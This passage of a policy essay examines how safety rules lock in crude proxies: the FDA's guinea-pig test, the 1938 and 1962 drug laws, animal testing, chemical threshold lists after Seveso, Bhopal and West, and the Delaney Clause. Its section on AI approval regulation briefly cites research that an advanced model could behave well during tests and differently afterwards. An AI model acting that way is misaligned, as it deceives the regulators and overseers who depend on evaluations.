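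This was a good proxy in 1909, when chemists could not analyse a serum in any detail and no rules governed how factories worked. The FDA introduced manufacturing rules in 1963, and manufacturers later developed specific tests for the contaminants each process might leave. Garbe, Ausborn and colleagues reviewed past results in *Historical Data Analyses and Scientific Knowledge Suggest Complete Removal* and recommended dropping the test. EFPIA's *Position paper on rationale for removing abnormal toxicity testing* adds that the test had not changed since around 1940. EFPIA represents European drug companies, which pay for the testing, but a World Health Organization committee also concluded in 2018 that the test should be dropped.

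The test also hindered cell therapy, a new kind of treatment in which a laboratory takes cells from a patient or donor, alters or multiplies them, and gives them to the patient, sometimes within hours. The FDA exempted some other biotechnology products in 1996 and cell therapies in 1998, when it acknowledged that a seven-day test would have made many of these therapies impossible to use. A proposal to let other manufacturers apply for exemptions met objections and was not adopted until 2003.

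According to the *General safety* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), manufacturers could also ask the FDA to approve a variation under a neighbouring equivalence clause, which accepted methods that gave at least as much assurance of safety. This probably helped little, because it is hard to prove that a specific chemical test is equivalent to one meant to detect anything poisonous, and makers of cell therapies needed to avoid the week-long wait altogether.

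The FDA's 2015 final rule removed the test from the regulations, but not from the licences of individual products. A manufacturer that wanted to stop testing had to file a supplement to its licence, and could generally sell the product made without the test 30 days later. The FDA declined a suggestion from an animal-welfare group or trade association to charge fees to companies that kept testing. Europe dropped the test in 2019. China, Japan and Russia still required it in 2020, as Lei and colleagues report, so a company selling the same vaccine there had to keep injecting animals.

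In 1998 the FDA said the relevant advances in manufacturing had come in the previous 15 years, or since about 1983. Counting from then, the first exemption took 13 years and full removal took 32. The change came out of two general reviews of old regulations, one under President Clinton and one under President Obama, rather than a second disaster. Meanwhile, the FDA had stopped writing new test methods into its general regulations and put them in each product's licence instead. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the agency's reason for doing the same with potency standards: "the potential for impeding scientific progress".

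### The Elixir and the law of 1938

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour and appearance of this "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but did no safety tests. The 1906 law then in force, as *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes, banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but not untested ones. The FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

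Most of the act that followed in June 1938 came from a bill that vLex's *Act of 1938* (2022) dates to 1933. But legislators added the section on new drugs after the deaths, and so wrote it in a few months. If haste produces crude proxies, this section should contain one.

The 1938 drug law did not lock in particular tests. U.S. Congress (1938) told the government to refuse a new drug if the manufacturer's evidence did not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it was safe. The tests that meet this standard change as science does, and the provision does not mention animals. It even allowed the government to suspend a drug already on sale if "tests by new methods" showed it to be unsafe. The Delaney Clause of 1958, by contrast, banned cancer-causing food additives outright.

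The weak part was the deadline, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government postponed it. The government could postpone it only until 180 days after filing at the latest. The law did not stop companies from developing drugs. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, they had filed 13,000 applications by 1962.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

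One of those applications, filed by the William S. Merrell Company in September 1960, was for thalidomide. The FDA gave it to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She found the safety evidence inadequate, especially on nerve damage, and each time she sent the application back as incomplete, the 60 days started again. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to missing and shortened limbs in newborns. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some because Merrell had already given tablets to doctors for loosely run trials.

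The existing law therefore kept thalidomide off the American market. The gap was in the rules for trials, and the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) closed it. Companies had to keep records of their trials, and doctors generally had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent. The act also ended automatic approval.

The law's best-known change required manufacturers to show that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and would not have been kept off the market by it. Senator Estes Kefauver had proposed an efficacy rule in 1961, after long hearings on drug prices. The episode fits Kingdon's account of ready-made proposals.

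### What did the efficacy rule cost?

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the rule in 1973. He used data from before the act to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 without the act. He predicted roughly 40 a year, but companies introduced about 16.

Peltzman valued the missing drugs by estimating how much more than the market price buyers would have paid for them. He weighed this loss against the money the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if doctors had often prescribed useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned which ones didn't work, and should have fallen less once the law required screening. He found little difference, so he estimated that the saving was small. He concluded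 that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

In 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected to Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's value. The case for the law was that doctors and patients often cannot tell whether a drug works. Many patients get better anyway, so a useless drug can keep selling for decades.

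A more direct check began in 1966, when the National Academy of Sciences agreed to help the FDA review the claims made for drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, according to an Academy document. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. This count does not show how much people spent on those products, but it is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that waste was minor.

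The fall in new drugs also had other causes. It began before 1962, and it happened in Britain too, where the law did not yet require proof of efficacy. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain between the early and late 1960s. If Britain shows what would have happened without the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. That is still a large effect, though much smaller than the one Peltzman's method gives.

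The pharmacologist William Wardell called the result a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached British patients first. For example, American doctors waited years longer than British ones for approval to treat angina and high blood pressure with the beta blocker propranolol. Patients who died waiting for a drug are harder to count than the victims of a bad one, so officials have more reason to fear approving too early than too late. But British patients also got practolol, another beta blocker, which the FDA never approved. It damaged some people's eyes and abdominal lining before its maker withdrew it.

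Congress tackled the delay in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. That year the FDA also adopted a faster route for drugs against serious diseases, after years of protests by people with AIDS. By the 2000s the FDA was usually quicker than its European counterpart. Both reforms left the efficacy requirement in place, so staffing and procedures had caused much of the lag, rather than the wording of the 1962 act.

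### Where did animal testing become compulsory?

The 1962 act was the first of the three to mention animal tests, but it did not require them. It said regulations on trials "may, within the discretion of the Secretary" make a company report preclinical tests "(including tests on animals)" before giving a drug to people. The FDA chose to use this power, but its regulation on starting a trial calls for studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro" (in cells or tissue outside the body), which allows an alternative to animal tests. The usual practice of testing a drug on one rodent and one other species comes mostly from guidelines that regulators and companies wrote together.

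The clearest requirement to use animals came much later, in a 2010 law that did not follow a disaster. Under that law, applications for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biologics, had to include animal studies unless the FDA waived them. So most of the requirement came from agency practice, and the strictest statutory wording was less than thirteen years old when Congress removed it.

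Thalidomide is an odd argument for animal tests. The drug had seemed remarkably safe in rodents. When researchers later gave it to pregnant animals, it caused clear birth defects in rabbits and monkeys but few in rats and mice. If a rule in 1960 had required tests on pregnant rats, the drug might have passed.

### How well do animals predict harm to people?

In 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic to people. Animal studies had shown the same kind of harm for 71% of the toxic effects when results from rodents and other species were combined, and for 43% with rodents alone. People on both sides of the debate quote these results, but the figures cover only drugs known to be harmful.

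Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 new drugs damage the liver, and an animal test flags 14 of the 20. If it also flags 8 of the 80 harmless drugs, then 78 drugs pass and 6 of them are harmful, so the risk falls from 20% to about 8%. But if it flags 56 of the harmless drugs, only 30 pass and 6 of them are harmful, so the risk is still 20%. The test catches 70% of the harmful drugs in both cases, but in the second it also rejects 70% of the harmless ones, so its result gives no information about whether a drug is harmful.

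Bailey (2014), who then worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, used a much larger set of drugs to measure both kinds of error. A toxic reaction in rats, mice or rabbits was some evidence of the same harm in people, but the absence of a reaction was very weak evidence of safety. The data probably make animal tests look less accurate than they are, because companies abandon many drugs after bad animal results. Those drugs never reach people, so nobody can count them as successes for the test.

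The alternatives include tests on human cells, computer models, and organ chips, which are small devices that keep human cells alive in organ-like conditions. The best-known result is for a liver chip made by Emulate. Lorna Ewart and colleagues at the company tested 27 drugs on 870 chips. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers despite passing animal tests, and gave no false alarms. This result is impressive, but few of the 27 drugs were harmless, and a liver chip cannot reveal damage to the heart or to a fetus.

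### Did the rule hold the alternatives back?

In December 2022 Congress passed the *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* as part of a $1.7 trillion spending bill, as Buntz (2022) reported in *Congress passes FDA act that would do away with animal testing requirement*. The act replaced "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" with "nonclinical tests". It still allows animal tests, but the new term also covers cell tests, chips and computer models.

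The FDA's regulations did not change to match the law. In May 2025 dozens of them still called for animal tests without offering another option, according to the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0 Fact Sheet* (2025) from Animal Wellness Action, a campaign group. Congress evidently saw the same problem, as both the Senate and the House have passed a follow-up bill. The House text of the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), from July, would give the FDA one year to replace references to "animal" tests that were still in listed regulations more than three years after the law changed.

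The agency's plans have changed faster than its regulations. In April 2025 it published a roadmap for making animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Europe is also moving gradually. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026) would let companies use records of rats from past studies in place of a live control group. It covers only early studies that help choose doses, and companies would still give the drug to live rats.

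Williams, in a law article against animal testing, argues that American testing protocols did not make use of newer methods. Companies did neglect those methods, but that doesn't show that the law was the reason. The FDA accepted some replacements long before Congress changed the law in December 2022. In 2011 it approved a cell-based test for the strength of Botox, which Allergan had spent about ten years developing and which replaced most of the company's use of mice for that purpose. Emulate's liver results appeared in the same month as the change in the law, so the old wording had little time to obstruct that evidence. European law has required researchers since 2010 to use a recognised non-animal method wherever one exists, and European companies still test drugs on animals.

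The stronger argument is that companies have an incentive to keep running animal studies. A company with a new drug loses money for every month of delay, and it knows that reviewers are used to animal data, so it may run the animal study even where the regulations allow something else. Nobody then collects the evidence that would make reviewers trust the alternative. Such caution is hard to document, because a company that expects a refusal doesn't apply to use an alternative, and the FDA keeps most of its correspondence about unapproved drugs confidential. The word "animal" in dozens of regulations must have strengthened the habit, but it is unknown how much of the delay in replacing animal tests came from that wording and how much from unfinished science.

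### The drug rules against the five tests

| | General safety test | 1938 safety review | 1962 efficacy rule | Animal tests before trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did an accident prompt it? | Indirectly; officials added it after the 1902 act | Yes | The accident carried an older proposal | Partly |
| Was it hasty? | No | Yes | No | The 1962 wording, partly |
| Was the proxy poor? | Good at first, then decayed | The act fixed no proxy | Good, but costly to measure | Weak, though little else existed in 1962 |
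| Did it block a better method? | Yes, cell therapies until 1998 | No | It delayed good drugs, but no better test of efficacy | Not shown |
| What revised it, and when? | Agency reviews, 13 to 32 years after better methods | Thalidomide, after 24 years | Fees and protests sped up reviews after 30 years | Congress in 2022; regulations still pending |

The general safety test is the only clear case of lock-in. Specialists designed it years after the deaths in St Louis, and their successors could have dropped it without asking Congress. But the section written in haste after the Elixir deaths gave Kelsey enough discretion to stop thalidomide. In these cases, lock-in depended more on how specific a rule was than on how quickly it was written.

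### Could drug-style approval work for AI?

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested to Congress that AI needed something like the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what that would involve. They call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator can say no, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with it because they will need its approval for future drugs.

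For this to work, the regulator has to know what the product is and who makes it. It also needs tests that measure the risk and a way to detect companies that skip them or sell in secret. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver, and insurers rarely pay for an unlisted medicine.

Frontier AI models meet these conditions less well. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new software after its release, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. Nobody has a full list of what could go wrong or knows how likely each failure is. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, as banks did in the stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also mention research suggesting that an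 advanced model could learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. A failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model, so a regulator might have to approve it before training begins.

They don't think this makes approval impossible. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. If costs fall, small developers will be harder to find. The drug system is also incomplete. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

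The comparison also shows why the 1938 wording would be hard to copy. "All methods reasonably applicable" was useful because toxicologists had methods to apply, and Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology. A regulator with the same words but no established tests would have to choose some early ones, and companies would then build their work around them. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) hopes that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. However, the FDA took 43 years to revoke the guinea-pig test, though it could have done so at any time after it took over biologics in 1972.

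## Why did lists of dangerous chemicals miss later explosions?

The guinea-pig test was a crude requirement, whereas the crude part of chemical safety law is the list of substances and quantities that determines which sites the rules cover. Europe and the United States both adopted such lists after disasters at Seveso in Italy and Bhopal in India.

### Two runaway reactions and three rules

In July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso and released a cloud containing dioxin, which is extremely poisonous. Nobody died in the days that followed, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, and the resulting reaction released about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas over the city.

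The European Community's first Seveso directive, passed in 1982, named dangerous substances, set a threshold quantity for each, and required the operators of larger sites to explain to the authorities how they controlled the hazards. The Community tightened the directive after Bhopal, and again after a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986.

The United States took longer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, proposed its process-safety rule in 1990, the year after an explosion at a Texas plastics plant killed 23 people. Congress then ordered OSHA to finish the rule, which it did in 1992, and told EPA to write another one to protect the public. EPA published its list in 1994 and followed it in 1996 with prevention requirements modelled partly on OSHA's, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

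OSHA and EPA both listed methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, but OSHA set the threshold at 250 pounds and EPA set it at 10,000. OSHA was trying to protect workers near the tank and EPA was trying to protect people beyond the fence, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a factor of 40 shows how much judgment can go into setting a fixed threshold.

The Seveso accident was also an awkward basis for a list of stored chemicals, because the dioxin came from a runaway reaction rather than the plant's stocks. European law now deals with this by counting substances that could form when a process gets out of control.

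### How 10,000 pounds of ammonia brings a site under the rules

Anhydrous ammonia, a common refrigerant and fertiliser, has a threshold quantity of 10,000 pounds under both American rules. A company has to add together the contents of tanks that are connected or close enough for one accident to involve both. The sites in this table are invented.

| Site | OSHA's rule | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cold store with 12,000 pounds in one system | Applies | Applies |
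| The same store after cutting its stock to 9,000 pounds | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Two connected tanks of 6,000 pounds each | Applies | Applies |
| Two tanks of 6,000 pounds each, far apart | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Fertiliser dealer with 50,000 pounds, selling mostly to farmers | Exempts it as a retailer | Applies |

Under OSHA's rule, a site above the threshold must run a safety programme with 14 parts, including a study of what could go wrong. EPA also requires an analysis of the worst possible release and a plan for dealing with it. A site below the threshold has none of these duties. If a site's only regulated process drops below the threshold, EPA expects the site to deregister within six months.

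### What the lists left out

The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules. Its 2002 report, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, covers 167 serious American accidents from January 1980 to June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

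OSHA's rule covered the chemicals in 30% of these accidents and did not cover them in 50%. For EPA's rule, the figures were 20% and 60%. CSB could not classify the remaining 20% under either rule. Many of the accidents happened before the rules existed, so the study measures how well the lists matched the danger rather than how regulated firms behaved. The match may have been worse than these figures indicate, because CSB often did not know how much of a chemical was present. Some accidents with listed chemicals may have happened at sites that held too little of them for the rules to apply.

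OSHA's choice of reactive chemicals was weak from the start. It took them from a 1975 publication by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire codes. NFPA had rated 325 substances from 0 to 4 to tell firefighters how unstable each one was by itself, and OSHA listed the 38 rated 3 or 4. NFPA changed some ratings in 1991, a year before OSHA finished, but OSHA used the old ones. Only about 10% of the 167 accidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4, while nearly 60% involved one rated 0 or not rated. NFPA told CSB that the ratings were not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list.

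EPA avoided this mistake by not listing any substances for reactivity. It said it had not found a technically sound way to identify reactive substances.

A longer list would not have solved the problem, because 36% of the accidents happened when incompatible chemicals came together. A list of *n* chemicals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The 131 distinct chemicals on OSHA's list make 8,515 pairs, and the roughly 200,000 chemicals in national and international regulations make about 20 billion. Temperature, pressure and impurities also affect how chemicals react. But a plant that uses 20 chemicals has only 190 pairs to check, few enough to put on a chart, and seven of the nine companies in a CSB survey used such charts. Published literature had already described more than 90% of the hazards behind the accidents.

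CSB therefore asked OSHA to cover dangerous combinations and process conditions, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off or a site's accident history. It also wanted every hazard analysis to examine reactions explicitly, and it asked EPA for similar changes. New Jersey showed that this was workable in 2003, when it began to regulate mixtures that could release at least 100 calories per gram, with lower threshold quantities for the more energetic ones.

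Six labour unions asked OSHA to extend its list of dangerous chemicals after an explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers in 1995. The chemical and oil industries replied that the changes would bring little benefit at a high cost, much of it to small businesses. OSHA put the question on its agenda in May 2001 and took it off in December. After the CSB study, the head of OSHA indicated that the agency would rely on guidance and the "general duty clause", according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*.

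OSHA's general duty clause sets a general standard that employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, so in principle it covers unlisted chemicals. But OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, and there was no industry standard for managing reactive chemicals to help prove this. EPA has a similar clause, but by 2002 it had used it to issue an order over a reactive hazard only once.

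EPA also said that the 1990 statute required it to name each substance and did not let it define a class. The legislature's wording did get in the way of a better test, though it did not stop EPA from adding individual chemicals.

### The explosion at West

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off an explosion of about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, twenty minutes after the first emergency call. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. Ammonium nitrate, a widely used fertiliser that can detonate in an intense fire, was on neither American list. According to Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives*, the CSB found that OSHA had inadvertently left it off, although it was reactive enough to qualify.

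EPA's rule did apply to the site because of its ammonia, but the company's analysis of a possible accident considered only an ammonia leak, according to CSB's *Preliminary Findings of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. OSHA's rule did not apply even to the ammonia, because it exempted retailers. OSHA had come to treat any business as a retailer if it earned more than half its income by selling such chemicals to the people who used them, even when it sold them in bulk.

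CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) suggests that if OSHA's rule had covered the ammonia, the company might have noticed the danger from the ammonium nitrate stored nearby. This is possible, but EPA already required a review of the ammonia hazards at West, and that had not led the company to recognize the ammonium nitrate danger.

An older OSHA rule on explosives did cover ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but it was a weak design rule. It allowed wooden bins in wooden buildings and required sprinklers only where a site held more than 2,500 tons, about 80 times the amount that exploded. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. Better methods were available. British guidance from 1996 recommended buildings made of materials that do not burn, and European farmers widely used a blend of ammonium nitrate and limestone that is much harder to detonate. American rules allowed the company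 to use these methods but did not require it to.

Little changed afterwards. President Obama ordered the agencies to improve chemical safety, and in July 2015 OSHA narrowed the retail exemption, which would have brought more than 3,800 fertiliser dealers under its rule. The dealers' trade associations sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the change because OSHA had not followed the formal procedure for making a rule. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* called on EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its list, and on OSHA either to add it or to strengthen the explosives rule. Neither agency has listed it. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that CSB also judged the Texas legislature's response "not entirely adequate".

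Europe moved faster after its own ammonium nitrate explosion, which killed about 30 people in Toulouse in 2001. Just over two years later, in December 2003, it amended the Seveso directive to cover the kind of reject material that had exploded. But the directive already covered the Toulouse factory, and the factory's safety studies had still not considered an explosion in the warehouse that exploded, much as West's had considered only ammonia.

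### Where the American rules stand

OSHA has added no chemical to its list since 1992. According to SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard*, OSHA asked in December 2013 for ideas on modernising the rule, finished reviewing the effects on small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022. Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda* reports that OSHA moved the project back to an earlier stage in 2024 and to the "long-term" part of its agenda in 2025. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* still lists it there, so OSHA expects to do nothing about it for at least twelve months.

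The 1990 statute requires EPA to review its list at least every five years, but the main changes have made the list shorter. EPA dropped high explosives in 1998, and in 1999 Congress removed propane and similar gases when companies burn them as fuel or sell them at retail.

EPA has changed the duties of listed sites under almost every president since 2017, while the criteria for which sites are covered have stayed as they were in the 1990s. It tightened the duties in 2017, reversed much of that in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. Each version led to lawsuits, and many of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed loosening the duties again, including the requirement for some plants to study safer technology. EPA expects the changes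 to save companies about $240 million a year. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

### Staying below the line

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. EPA's rule covers water that contains 20% ammonia or more once a site has 20,000 pounds of it, so suppliers sell a 19% solution, which many power plants use to clean their exhaust. A spill of the weaker solution gives off less gas, so some of the risk does disappear. But a plant needs about 50% more of the 19% solution than of a 29% one, and therefore more deliveries.

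Replacing one chemical with another can also move the danger somewhere else. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the main sewage works in Washington, D.C., switched from chlorine gas to bleach. This removed a serious threat to the city, but making the bleach still required chlorine. Fear of terrorism prompted the switch, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the threshold itself.

The best count of sites that responded to threshold quantities comes from a related programme. The Department of Homeland Security used thresholds to decide which chemical sites needed protection against terrorists, and it reported in 2013 that more than 3,000 sites had eliminated, reduced or otherwise changed their stocks. The figure does not separate plants that switched to a safer chemical from plants that ordered smaller loads more often.

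Suppose a plant uses 180,000 pounds of ammonia a year and stores up to 18,000 pounds, which requires ten deliveries a year. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the tank fails when full, and each delivery has a 1-in-1,000 chance of spilling 1,000 pounds. The average release is 18 pounds a year from the tank and 10 from deliveries, or 28 in total. If the plant cuts its maximum stock to 9,000 pounds, it needs twenty deliveries, and the average becomes 9 + 20 = 29 pounds. The worst accident is half as big, which is a real gain, but the average release barely changes.

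The plant has also dropped below the threshold, so it no longer has to run a safety programme. If the programme was halving the chance of both kinds of accident and the plant abandons it, the average release rises to 58 pounds a year, about twice what it was before the plant cut its stock.

Splitting stocks into smaller vessels can also weaken the duties of sites that stay in the programme. EPA's worst-case analysis generally starts from the largest single vessel, so a company that replaces one big tank with ten small ones can report a much smaller worst case, even if a fire could reach all ten. EPA has asked for public comment on this problem.

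A chemical can also be exempt from regulation because of the type of container it is in. OSHA exempts flammable liquids in tanks at atmospheric pressure, and a ruling in the Meer Corporation case extended the exemption to tanks connected to a regulated process. In comments to OSHA, CSB described continuing accidents at such tanks and asked the agency to clarify the exemption.

### Did accidents become rarer?

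The best defence of these rules is that they use a crude measure only to decide what they cover, as may also be true of the compute thresholds in AI laws. Beyond that, the rules are management-based and leave the choice of precautions to the company. OSHA expects equipment to follow good engineering practice, which private bodies update as knowledge improves. Where an engineering code only recommends a method, OSHA accepts a different one if the company has documented that it is at least as protective. This works much like an equivalence clause, so the rule should not hold back a safer method the way the guinea-pig test held back cell therapy.

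In 1999, a hydroxylamine explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania killed five people. EPA's rule did not cover hydroxylamine, according to CSB's *Incident Data* (2003), but OSHA's list did. CSB found that the company knew about the hazard but had evaluated it badly.

Accident figures are hard to interpret. Sites under EPA's rule reported about 150 accidents a year between 2004 and 2013 and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and other business groups said accidents were at "record lows" and credited companies' safety work within the flexible framework. Critics had already accused EPA of using outdated data and overstating the annual decline, and EPA (2020) answered them at length. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that releases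 that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50% in recent years.

Even an undisputed fall in accidents would not show that the rules caused it, since factories also closed or modernised over the same period. A good test would compare sites just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. For most of the rules' history this was nearly impossible, because only sites above the threshold had to report their accidents to EPA. Since 2020 CSB has required sites of any size to report releases that kill or seriously injure someone, which makes the comparison more feasible.

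### How the lists do on the five tests

Accidents prompted all three rules, but none was written hastily. Europe took six years after Seveso, and OSHA and EPA took seven and eleven after Bhopal. OSHA still used ratings from 1975, so the additional years did not produce a better measure of the danger from chemical reactions. The lists were more reasonable for poisonous gases such as ammonia and chlorine, because their danger depends heavily on which gas is present and how much of it there is.

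The claim does badly on the fourth test. The lists did not cover many dangerous processes, so the owners of those processes were free to use safer methods. The closest thing to a blocked method is CSB's proposal to regulate reactions by the energy they release, and EPA's reading of the 1990 statute hindered it.

Lock-in is much easier to find. CSB explained the weakness of the lists in 2002, and the explosion at West confirmed it eleven years later. Europe amended its directive a little over two years after the Toulouse explosion. OSHA and EPA could both have listed ammonium nitrate without a new act of Congress, but more than thirteen years after West, neither has. This is probably partly because the cost would fall on fertiliser dealers, whose trade associations could take OSHA to court, while most people living near the next warehouse did not know they had anything to ask for.

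## What happened when a law banned a property outright?

The Delaney Clause of 1958 bans a property instead of listing dangerous chemicals, so it also covers chemicals that nobody thought to list. If tests show that a food additive causes cancer in people or animals, the government may not approve it, however small the dose or useful the additive. Congress added similar clauses for colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

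### How the clause became law

No single disaster prompted the clause. In 1950 a House of Representatives committee led by James Delaney of New York began investigating chemicals in food. It reported in 1952, and Congress dealt with pesticides first. A 1954 law required the government to set limits, called tolerances, on the residue of each pesticide on raw crops by weighing the risk to health against the need for an adequate food supply. Hearings on food additives came later in the decade.

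The closest thing to a trigger for the Delaney clause was the FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a Ninth Circuit appeals-court ruling on the clause, calls this the main impetus. Delaney said the decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a complete ban looked like the only safe choice.

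The FDA opposed the clause, and the House committee left it out of the bill it published on July 28, 1958. Delaney then persuaded the committee to add it before the debate on August 13. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) finds signs of haste in those sixteen days. For example, the chairman's prepared remarks still described the bill without the clause. Delaney had already used the wording in a 1957 bill, but the committee apparently did not check how it fitted with the 1954 pesticide law, and this later caused most of the problems.

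Congress took more care in 1960, when it extended the ban to colours. A House committee first heard from scientists who thought safe doses were possible, and from others who wanted experts to decide each case. It rejected their proposals and chose almost the same words as before. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Health Secretary Arthur Flemming argued that scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer but had no reliable way to set a safe dose. He promised to ask Congress for more discretion once they had one.

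### How the ban grew while its words stayed the same

Chemists widened the ban by learning to measure smaller amounts. The law counts almost anything that can be expected to get into food as an additive, including chemicals from packaging. Suppose a plastic bottle releases 5 parts per billion of a chemical into a drink. Equipment that can detect only one part per million won't detect it, but equipment a thousand times as sensitive will, and the bottle's maker may then need approval for a food additive.

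Animal tests widened the ban further. Researchers can't feed an additive to millions of rats, so they feed large amounts to a few. If the amount people eat would give cancer to one rat in 10,000, a test on 50 rats would almost certainly miss it. At 1,000 times that dose, about five of the 50 would get cancer if the risk rose in proportion to the dose. This is a sensible way to find weak carcinogens, but the clause applies even if later research shows that the high dose caused the tumours in a way that a normal dose could not.

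The cosmetics industry's trade association told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, and that by 1978 they knew of 37, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. It said the animal carcinogens included essential nutrients such as vitamins C and D. The judges were not convinced that the ban threatened ordinary food, partly because the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe. Still, the ban had grown from covering a handful of substances to covering hundreds.

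### Why a safer pesticide could lose to a more dangerous one

The clause caused the most harm where it overlapped with the pesticide law. A cancer-causing pesticide residue from a raw crop was legal in processed food if its concentration stayed within the limit set for the raw crop. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, the residue legally counted as a food additive and the clause banned it.

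Suppose two pesticides each have a limit of 5 parts per million on raw tomatoes. One is a strong carcinogen that mostly washes off, leaving 2 parts per million in tomato paste. The other is a weak carcinogen that stays behind as the water boils away, so the paste contains 8 parts per million. Only the paste with the strong carcinogen is legal. The National Research Council gives the fungicide benomyl as a real example of a pesticide that concentrates in tomato products.

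EPA, which took over setting pesticide limits, known as tolerances, in 1970, made the effect larger. Under what GAO, Congress's audit office, calls the "coordination policy", a pesticide that could not get a tolerance for a processed food also lost its tolerance for the raw crop. A pesticide that could not get a tolerance for tomato paste could therefore be kept off tomatoes altogether.

EPA also treated old and new pesticides differently. It used the clause to refuse some new uses of weak carcinogens, but by 1987 it had not used it to revoke any existing tolerance, usually because it lacked acceptable data on the older products. EPA could refuse a new, weakly carcinogenic pesticide with good test results while farmers went on spraying a more dangerous one that nobody had tested properly. This is the "Delaney paradox" in the 1987 report's subtitle. The National Research Council estimated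 that about 90% of the cancer risk from pesticides in food came from tolerances granted before 1978.

The difference in risk could be large. EPA was allowing some pesticides with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. If 10 million people ate food treated with such a pesticide, up to 1,000 of them would get cancer from it. A new pesticide with a risk of 1 in 5 million would cause two cancers, so refusing to let it replace the old one would lead to up to 998 more people getting cancer.

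The council also compared four possible policies for 28 pesticides that were known or suspected to cause tumours.

| Policy | Estimated cancer risk removed |
|---|---|
| No such residues in any food | 100% |
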